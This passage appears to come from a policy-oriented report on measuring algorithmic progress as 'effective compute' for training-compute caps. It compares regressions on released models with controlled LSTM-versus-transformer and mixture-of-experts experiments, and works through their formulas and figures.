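|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 9.5 points | 6.9 points |
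| HumanEval (programming) | 8.1 points | 6.9 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

Across all benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Most of the useful features described the training data. Models trained on more code did better at programming, but those trained on more than about 20% to 25% code did worse on language tasks. Apart from features that reflect size, such as layer width, architecture mattered little. The largest corrected effect, for a design that saves memory in the attention mechanism, was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

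That last result does not show that architecture is unimportant for effective compute, because nearly all the design choices in the sample are variations on the same dense transformer and the study excluded mixture-of-experts models. Liu and colleagues say that how to represent such models by their features is an open problem. Their method also predicts only within the range of its data, so it could not extend the dense models' line to a higher score.

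Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Performance*, used a much larger sample, with about 6,000 scored open models, and fewer features. Their best method accounted for 58% to 81% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark, compared with 32% to 54% for ordinary linear regression. Model size and release date were the most important predictors. Wang and colleagues explain that the date is a proxy for better training techniques and for the growth in training data, from 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA to about 15 trillion for recent models. Because their main regressions have no variable for tokens, the release date reflects extra compute as well as better methods, and a regulator who read its effect as algorithmic progress would count that compute twice.

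### What released models leave out

Data quality is the most serious omission. Suppose the true slope of scores on compute is 0.6, and companies that use ten times as much compute also buy better data, which raises scores by another 0.2. A regression without a measure of data quality would estimate a slope of 0.8. With a period coefficient of 0.7, the estimated gain would be 10^(0.7/0.8), or 7.5, when the true gain is 10^(0.7/0.6), or about 15. Developer indicators remove part of this bias, but not the part that arises when one company uses better data for its larger models. Errors in measuring compute bias the estimated gain in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which bias is larger in the data of Mertens and colleagues.

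As with distillation, part of what looks like data quality may be another model's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this problem for synthetic data, which a larger model can write for a smaller one. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data. If larger models produced that data, some of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage in the regression comes from those models' compute.

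These samples also include only models that developers chose to release. A developer can drop a cheap small model that turns out badly, but is more likely to release an expensive one even if it scores poorly. The small models in the sample would then be unusually good for their compute, and the estimated slope would be too flat. Liu and colleagues checked for a related bias, in which the noisiest results look the most impressive, and found that the architectural effects remained small after correcting for it. They could not correct for designs that failed so badly that no one published them.

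Missing characteristics are a practical obstacle even among open models. In Wang and colleagues' data, the number of parameters is missing for 18% of entries and the width of an important type of layer for 21%. One model is recorded as having 8,928 layers, although three-quarters of models have 32 or fewer. A statistical agency can check a doubtful entry by sending a price collector back to the shop. A regulator could require developers to report parameters, tokens and hardware, which would remove the worst errors in C, but there is no agreed unit for reporting data quality.

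Better disclosure would do more to improve predictions than to identify causes. Good predictions can be enough for a price index, as Pakes found with computers. But effective compute is a claim about how the reference model would have performed with more training compute, so the slope has to measure the causal effect of compute. The distinction would matter even more if a regulator assigned multipliers to design features. Suppose the regression gave a high coefficient to a type of normalisation only because the best developers use it. A developer could then lower its model's effective compute by going back to the older type, with almost no loss in performance.

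Liu and colleagues state that their results are associations. They tested two of them by training small models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data, keeping the rest of the method the same. The results mostly agreed with the regression, including on the best share of code, although the predicted harm from web text to truthfulness was less clear. Each run used only 10 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual rule, which is several hundred thousand times less than a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

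## The change from recurrent networks to transformers

Most language models were recurrent networks in the mid-2010s, and transformers replaced them after 2017. Recurrent networks are still easy to train, so researchers can check a regression's estimate of the transformer's advantage against an experiment.

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time. After each token it updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory, then predicts the next token from that memory. The standard version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what the memory keeps and discards. A transformer uses attention instead of a running memory, so during training it can process a whole passage at once.

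### A regression with an indicator for the transformer

The eight-month halving time cited earlier comes from a regression in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Its measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a test text. It starts from an equation for dense transformers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

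N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms are the loss that comes from having a limited model and limited data. The regression then assumes that later models use both resources better:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Effective parameters (N_eff) and effective data (D_eff) replace N and D in the loss equation, and effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. If N_eff and D_eff each grow by 50% in a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold without any extra operations. This approach is similar to a time-dummy method, but it uses a smooth trend instead of an indicator for each period.

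Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The paper describes this as a naive extrapolation, and its data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. (Gundlach and colleagues give the dates for the extrapolation as 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset.)

To estimate the transformer's share, the paper adds an architecture indicator that multiplies the loss by a constant if the model is a transformer. Using 103 transformers and 127 other models, it estimates that the transformer architecture lowers loss by 5.4%. Loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so an older design would need much more compute to match that reduction. If loss were proportional to C^−0.025, for example, the older design would need (1/0.946)⁴⁰, or about 9 times as much compute. The paper estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3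 to 34.5.

Later work sometimes quotes a much higher figure. Gundlach and colleagues write that the 2024 paper attributes a 60-fold gain to the transformer. The paper does mention a 61-fold gain, but that figure comes from an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a transformer with an older model on English-to-French translation.

At 10²² FLOP the estimated gain is 8.4, so it hardly changes over a thousandfold range of compute. This is mostly because the equation lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. The paper also reports versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the main one. The data are therefore compatible with either a constant or a growing advantage.

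### Developers choose how much to train

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the regression treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. In a simplified version with data as the only resource, the true relation is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε measures how much better a developer's methods are than the trend for that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β. The regression has no measure of ε, so any link between skill and the amount of data distorts the estimate of β.

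The distortion can go either way. If skilled developers also have the largest datasets, the regression overestimates β and underestimates progress, as it does when data quality goes unmeasured. But a developer with better methods might beat its rivals with less data and so not collect more, in which case the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

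Experiments that hold the training method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the regression puts it at about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the regression may overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years is roughly threefold a year, and one-ninth of that growth rate would give a threefold gain over the whole nine years. That correction is probably too large, because experiments have found bigger gains from the transformer alone. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggests one, which is that most of its models fall in a range of compute where the two slopes are hard to tell apart.

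Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since written for Epoch AI that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The objection applies to almost any estimate from released models, including the 809-model regression. To address it, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers, rather than market conditions, decide how much compute each method gets.

### Training both designs side by side

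Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text and with the same division of text into tokens. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the parameters) separately for each design. One set of transformers had modern components, and another had four components replaced by versions from around 2017. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

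L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss, so the left side is the part of the loss that training can reduce.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The second figure may already involve some extrapolation, because by the usual rule the largest LSTM used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the fitted curve does not reach 2.5 until several times that amount.

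The exponents explain why the gain f(C) grows. If a is the LSTM's exponent and b the transformer's, equal performance at C and C/f(C) means

A_LSTM × C^−a = A_transformer × (C/f(C))^−b

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

The fitted exponents give 1 − a/b = 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 10⁰·²⁸, or about 1.9. The gain is constant only if a equals b, as a hedonic regression with a simple indicator for architecture assumes. To let the slope differ between architectures, the regression must include a term multiplying the indicator by the logarithm of compute, and estimating that term requires models of both designs at several scales.

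A single factor works much better for changes within the transformer family. Early and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. This approximation weakens over wide ranges of compute. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 2 at 10²².

Other research also finds that gains depend on the accuracy or scale at which they are measured. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.7 months. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, based mainly on a review of earlier studies. In its tests on a model with 165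 million parameters, three smaller innovations together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold.

### From small models to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of notable models in later years. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's gain is a factor of about 77. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, it is 352. If the extrapolation is right, a regulator who had measured the gain on small models and used the same multiplier in 2023 would have underestimated it by a factor of tens.

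Their reconstruction of progress up to 2023 has two other parts. The first is a gain of a factor of 3.7 from a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but in 2022 the team behind the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. This gain also depends on scale, though it does not rise steadily with it. The published formula gives about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.0 at 10¹⁹ and 3.4 at 10²². The second part is a factor of 2.6 from innovations whose gain is about the same at every scale. The total gain is about 3,360.

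The experiments and the 2024 regression divide up progress in almost opposite ways.

| | 2024 regression | Extrapolated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 22,000 | 3,360 |
| Gain from the transformer | 9.6 | 352 |
| Gain from everything else | about 2,300 | about 10 |

One likely reason is that the regression gives the transformer a nearly fixed advantage. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, illustrates the problem with a simple case. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018, then keep increasing compute without improving their methods again. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, a comparison with LSTMs will show a further tenfold gain in efficiency after 2018, even though methods have not changed since then.

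A reader of the essay replied that the regression might avoid this mistake. Its data include transformers of many sizes from the same years, so if later transformers did no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the estimated trend should be flat. That would hold in a large and varied sample, but in this sample compute and publication date rise closely together.

### The choice of reference

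When an efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose design stays the same while their training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the gain over dense transformers does not grow. The gain over LSTMs, however, grows by about 63% a year because each new model is larger.

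The table works this through for three years, with an invented starting gain of 3,000 over LSTMs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Gain over a dense transformer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective compute, dense reference | 2.0 × 10²² | 8.2 × 10²² | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Gain over an LSTM | 3,000 | 4,890 | 7,970 |
| Effective compute, LSTM reference | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

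Both references rank the three models in the same order, so a regulator could set a cap in either unit. A cap of 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the LSTM reference would stop the series at the same model as a cap of 8.2 × 10²² FLOP with the dense reference. But no constant factor converts one unit into the other. The ratio between them is 1,500 in year 1, and applying it in year 3 would give an LSTM-reference estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²⁷.

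Researchers also have to extrapolate further from an old reference, because nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like 10²⁶ FLOP. If the older design stops improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute will let it match the new one, and the gain is undefined. A more recent reference requires less extrapolation, but the gain may still vary with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones probably grows with compute too.

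### Separate gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also tested individual components by changing one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. These changes gave modest efficiency gains, by factors of 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula that determines each artificial neuron's output), 1.44 for a newer encoding of word order, and up to 1.87 for changes in normalisation. If the separately measured gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss level used in these tests, but the measured figure was 7.9. The four components that distinguish the modern transformer from the early one gave a combined gain of only 1.33, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55.

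They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than in the original car because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, reverting one component of a modern transformer may reduce performance by more than that component contributed to progress.

A hedonic regression with a separate term for each design feature has the same problem. Adding terms on a logarithmic scale multiplies the gains, so a regulator who multiplied published figures for each feature could assign a model far too much effective compute. The usual solution is to add a term for each pair of features, but five features require ten extra terms, and few models have the unusual combinations needed to estimate them.

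But the discrepancy may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 7.9 and the 1.33 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training runs would give 5.9 for the modern transformer over the LSTM and 2.7 for the modern transformer over the early one. The ratio of these implies a gain of about 2.2 from the LSTM to the early transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55 gives a prediction of 7.8 against a measured 5.9, a much smaller gap than 21.7 against 7.9.

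### How far the small experiments reach

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The extrapolation to 2023 extends to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM, and Ho calls it heroic in the Epoch AI article. He still largely accepts that gains depend on scale, but adds that this dependence could change at larger scales, so an exponent measured on tiny models may not hold.

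The fits are very good within the tested range, with errors of at most 0.001 in the exponents. But a small change in an exponent has a large effect when the fits are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their published estimate has also changed. Their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference gives 6,930, about twice the current figure. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size at the scale of a training cap.

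Better tuning might also make the LSTM's curve steeper and reduce the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Longer training passages, however, might widen the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts, where a recurrent network has to carry information through many updates.

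The experiments also leave out many of the changes developers have made. A commenter on the February 2026 essay listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the researchers replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023 and that most of those techniques came later.

The main consequence for a cap on training compute is that past trends may overstate how quickly capability can grow under it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Forethought makes a more moderate calculation from an earlier version of the experiments' results. From 2017 to 2025, developers who kept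 increasing compute gained a factor of 21,400, while one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gained a factor of 155, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers.

That calculation leaves out the effect of better training data, because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If he is right, models under a fixed cap could keep improving even when their architecture and compute stay the same.

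## Mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have trained hundreds of mixture-of-experts models alongside dense ones, so they can measure much of what they had to extrapolate for the transformer. Their estimates of the compute-equivalent gain still range from about 1.4 to more than 7, mainly because they studied different designs and held different factors constant.

### Routing and the two parameter counts

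Each layer of a dense transformer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward networks in place of the one, and these are the experts. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure. A small component called the router gives each expert a score s for the token and selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is then

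y = Σ gᵢ × (output of expert i), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where both sums cover only the selected experts. If the router selects two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other experts do no work for that token. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token. Developers also penalise uneven routing during training, because otherwise the router may send most tokens to a few experts.

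The number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token, and the number of total parameters determines the memory needed. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) points out that computers must store every expert's weights even though each token uses only a few experts, and warns against inferring efficiency from active parameters alone.

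Neither the total nor the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model predicts its performance. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion active, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion in total and 0.85 billion active, and performs about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion. Ling-mini-beta therefore matches a smaller dense model despite having more total parameters, and the threefold difference in active parameters has little effect on performance.

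Two further characteristics help to explain this. The activation ratio, A, is the share of experts that process a given token, including shared ones. Ling-mini-beta selects 12 of 384 experts in a layer and adds one shared expert, so A is 13/385, or 3.4%. Expert granularity, G, measures how finely a design divides its experts:

G = 2 × model width / expert width

The model width is how many numbers represent each token between layers, and the expert width is the size of each expert's internal layer. A higher G means smaller experts.

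### Efficiency leverage

The most complete attempt to value these characteristics comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured what they call efficiency leverage:

EL = C_dense / C_experts

The compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense model is the compute the dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss.

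Tian and colleagues first found good training settings for each kind of model, because settings that suit a dense model can handicap a mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models did better with larger batches and more data. According to the fitted formulas, the best amount of training text at 10²⁰ FLOP is about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and 34 billion for a mixture-of-experts model. This may explain why Clark and colleagues (2022), who trained all their models on the same amount of text, found that the advantage of experts shrank at larger scale. Tian and colleagues think the larger mixture-of-experts models in that study had too little data.

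They then changed one characteristic at a time:

- With compute per token held constant, they raised the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss kept falling down to the lowest activation ratio, 0.8%.
- They divided 64 experts into as many as 512 smaller ones. Loss fell at first and then rose, with the best granularity around 12.
- They varied the share of experts that process every token, the number of ordinary dense layers at the start, and the split of compute between attention and experts. None of these mattered much, although having no shared expert was usually slightly worse than having one.

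The last result is open to dispute. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that the best split between attention and experts changes with compute and with the activation ratio, and that earlier laws don't capture this because they hold the split fixed. If so, the split is a characteristic that those laws omit.

Tian and colleagues combined their results into one formula:

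EL = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

The fitted coefficients are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Â is an adjusted activation ratio, approximately A + 0.0163. The adjustment makes the benefit of extra experts level off, since Â cannot fall below 0.0163 no matter how many experts a model has.

This formula is a hedonic function, with leverage in place of price and A, G and C as the characteristics. It avoids two problems of regressions on released models. First, it treats a dense model as one with an activation ratio of 100%, where the leverage is almost exactly 1. Mixture-of-experts models therefore differ from dense ones in degree, and the experiments cover the range in between. Second, one team trained every model, so differences in skill between developers do not affect the coefficients.

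Taking logarithms shows what the formula assumes:

ln EL = (a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G) × ln Â

Granularity and compute appear only in terms multiplied by ln Â, so the formula implies that both matter more in models with a lower activation ratio. That is plausible, but the experiments varied the activation ratio at only one granularity, and granularity at only one activation ratio. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed interactions. They did not test designs that combine very few active experts with very small ones, even if each value lies within the tested range.

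### A worked example

Take a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, trained with 10²² FLOP.

1. The adjusted activation ratio is 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473.
2. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444.
3. The granularity part is 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.205, where 3.585 is the base-2 logarithm of 12.
4. The leverage is 0.0473^(−0.649), or about 7.2.

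Tian and colleagues do not give the bases of the logarithms in this formula. Using base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduces their prediction of more than 7 for this design and gives a best granularity of about 11, as in the experiments. A natural logarithm for G would give 33. They also call d a positive constant, but leverage grows with compute only with the negative value, because Â is less than 1.

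The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute and for coarser experts. The largest training run used to fit the formula took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Leverage, G = 12 | Leverage, G = 2 | Position relative to the largest fitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.6 | 3.3 | within the range |
| 10²² | 7.2 | 5.3 | 17 times beyond |
| 10²⁴ | 11.5 | 8.4 | about 1,700 times beyond |
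| 10²⁶ | 18 | 13 | about 170,000 times beyond |

For the finer design, each tenfold increase in compute raises the leverage by about 26%. This growth depends on a single coefficient, d. If d were 25% smaller or larger and the leverage at 10²⁰ FLOP stayed the same, the leverage at 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 9 or 15 instead of 11.5. This range is much narrower than the one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

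### The test against a dense model

Tian and colleagues checked the formula by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by the six-operations rule and the dense model took 3.7 × 10²², a ratio of 7.1. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01. The formula predicts a leverage of about 6.5 for Ling-mini-beta's activation ratio and compute, which is close to the measured ratio even though the run used more than eight times the compute of the largest fitted run. The check covers only one pair of models, but it tests a prediction on a run outside the fitted data, and the estimates from released models have had no such test.

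However, the figure of 7 depends on the dense model's ratio of training tokens to parameters. It was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far more than the ratio that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute. Developers often accept this inefficiency because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The dense scaling law in Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, suggests that a larger dense model trained on less text could have reached the same loss with about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. Ling-mini-beta's gain over that model would be about 4. This estimate is rough because it applies one team's scaling law to another team's data.

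The two models had similar average scores across a wide range of benchmarks, 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model, but results on individual benchmarks varied a lot.

| Benchmark | Dense, 6.1 billion | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| BBH (varied, difficult reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
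| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |

A regulator who measured capability by BBH would estimate a gain well below 7, while one who used HumanEval-Plus would estimate a higher one. The HumanEval-Plus result is a little suspicious because both models scored higher on it than on HumanEval, even though it applies stricter tests to the same problems.

### Why other estimates are lower

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models with between 1 and 32 experts, one of which processes each token. For any given number of experts, their law has the same form as the usual loss equation for dense transformers. With N as active parameters and D as training tokens, the fitted equations for a dense model and for one with 32 experts are

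dense: L = 1.36 + 30.4/N^0.182 + 54.0/D^0.197

32 experts: L = 1.36 + 16.5/N^0.156 + 234.7/D^0.265

With the best N and D for each budget, a dense model needs about 2.9 times as much compute to match the loss of a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.5 times as much at 10²² and 4.1 times as much at 10²⁴. The largest run with 32 experts used only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so all three figures are extrapolations.

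One active expert out of 32 is an activation ratio of 3.1%, the same as in the worked example, but the gain at 10²² FLOP is half as large. Most of the difference comes from granularity. Ludziejewski and colleagues used experts as large as a dense model's feed-forward network, which corresponds to a G of about 0.67. With that value, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a leverage of 3.1, close to 3.5, although they did not test experts this coarse. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect finer experts to increase the benefit.

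The constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, taken from the literature, also fits this pattern. At 10²² FLOP, the leverage formula gives 2.1 for a model that activates a quarter of its experts at a granularity of 2. So a factor of 2 may be about right for a design with few, large experts and much too low for newer ones. A hedonic regression with a single indicator for mixture-of-experts models would estimate one average gain across all these designs, which would become outdated as developers used more and smaller experts.

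The two laws are harder to reconcile on how fast the gain grows with compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26% in one law and 10% in the other. Extrapolated to 10²⁶ FLOP, the first law gives a gain of 18 and the second a gain of 5. Granularity explains only part of this difference. The two teams also modelled loss differently. Ludziejewski and colleagues include a floor of 1.36 that no amount of training can remove, while Tian and colleagues fit a power law without a floor. Both forms can fit the same small runs well and still diverge at large scale.

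Theory may eventually help. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and when they change the exponents. A change in the exponents would make the gain grow with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. Under a compute cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work best at a fixed scale, and a scaling law fitted to today's designs would not include those methods.

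### Equal memory and equal data

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) made the strictest comparison and got the lowest estimate. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, they compared mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion.

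At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best mixture-of-experts model had a validation loss 0.0064 lower than the dense model's. A second dense model, with 1.8 times the compute, had a loss 0.0049 lower than the mixture-of-experts model's. Interpolating between the two dense models on a logarithmic scale of compute gives an effective compute gain of about 1.4 for the mixture-of-experts model. That model also needed 4.6 times as much text. When Li and colleagues limited it to the dense model's text, which it had to reuse, it kept most of its advantage in loss but did worse on knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version trained this way scored 24.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

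For a cap on training compute, 1.4 is probably too low. With 2 billion total parameters, the mixture-of-experts model has only about 0.4 billion active parameters, so using all the compute means training it on far more text than is ideal. A developer under such a cap can buy more memory and build a larger model. According to the equations fitted by Ludziejewski and colleagues, at 10²² FLOP the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters, and the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and roughly 265 billion in total.

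The comparison changes when memory is scarce. If the finished model must fit on one 80-gigabyte processor, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best number of experts is 16 at 10²² FLOP of training compute, 8 at 10²³ and 1 (a dense model) at 10²⁴. With eight such processors, the best number at 10²⁴ is 16. The gain from the architecture therefore depends on the memory available to run the finished model, which training compute doesn't measure.

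The same distinction explains why studies disagree about the best share of active parameters. Li and colleagues found that it was about 20% for both of their model sizes. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments and found that it falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. They recommend 5% to 9% once cost is taken into account. Tian and colleagues, however, found that fewer active experts always helped.

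All three results can be true because the studies held different quantities constant. Tian and colleagues kept the compute per token constant and added inactive experts, which makes the model larger. The other two teams kept total parameters constant, so a lower activation ratio leaves fewer parameters to process each token. The coefficient on the activation ratio could therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether the regression also includes total or active parameters. The unstable coefficients in Pakes's computer data had a similar cause.

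Mixture-of-experts models tend to use processors less efficiently than dense models because experts on different machines have to exchange data. Li and colleagues included the dense model with 1.8 times the compute partly for this reason. Lower efficiency does not affect a count of operations, but a regulator who estimates compute from processor-hours and assumes a dense model's utilisation will overstate a mixture-of-experts model's training compute, and then multiply the error by the gain.

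### Does lower loss mean better reasoning?

Most of these gains are measured in loss, but a cap is meant to limit what models can do, and lower loss does not always bring a matching gain in capability. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. Its mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on memory-intensive tasks but did worse on reasoning tasks.

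Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, all on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss, and accuracy on a trivia test and a common-sense test rose as the loss fell. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then declined, even though the loss kept falling. A separate set of models showed the same pattern on programming tests. At the same training loss, models with more active experts reasoned better.

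They also tested whether later training or test-time compute would remove the effect. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Estimating the gain from loss could therefore overstate such a model's effective compute on reasoning tasks, even after a developer has trained it to reason.

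The amount of training text probably explains much of this. Reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per total parameter, and with the text fixed at 125 billion tokens, each added expert lowered that ratio. Nakamura and colleagues say that more text could make models with many experts the better choice for reasoning too. Ling-mini-beta had 57 tokens per total parameter, and its average mathematics score was higher than its dense counterpart's, 34.7 to 32.9. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the best ratio. So the warning applies mainly to models with many experts and too little data, a combination leading developers seem to avoid.

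Even so, one multiplier cannot be right for every capability. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes the benefits of experts as very uneven across tasks. If a cap is meant to limit a particular danger, such as hacking, the gain that matters is the gain on related tasks. Loss is more practical, however, because researchers can measure it precisely on small models that would fail almost every question on a hard test.

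### When nobody trains large dense models

Every estimate in this section needs dense models for comparison, but by 2025 Nakamura and colleagues already called mixture-of-experts the de facto standard for leading models. Developers may keep training small dense models for devices with little memory, but those provide little evidence of how the two architectures compare at the scale where a cap applies.

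A regulator could pay for large dense models to serve as a reference, but checking a leverage of 11.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP would take a dense run of 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and few people would want to use the resulting model. That run would need about 300 times the compute used for the largest dense model in the test by Tian and colleagues.

The regulator would also have to choose the training recipe. A recipe with current data and methods would isolate the effect of the architecture, while one from the base period would show the total gain since that period.

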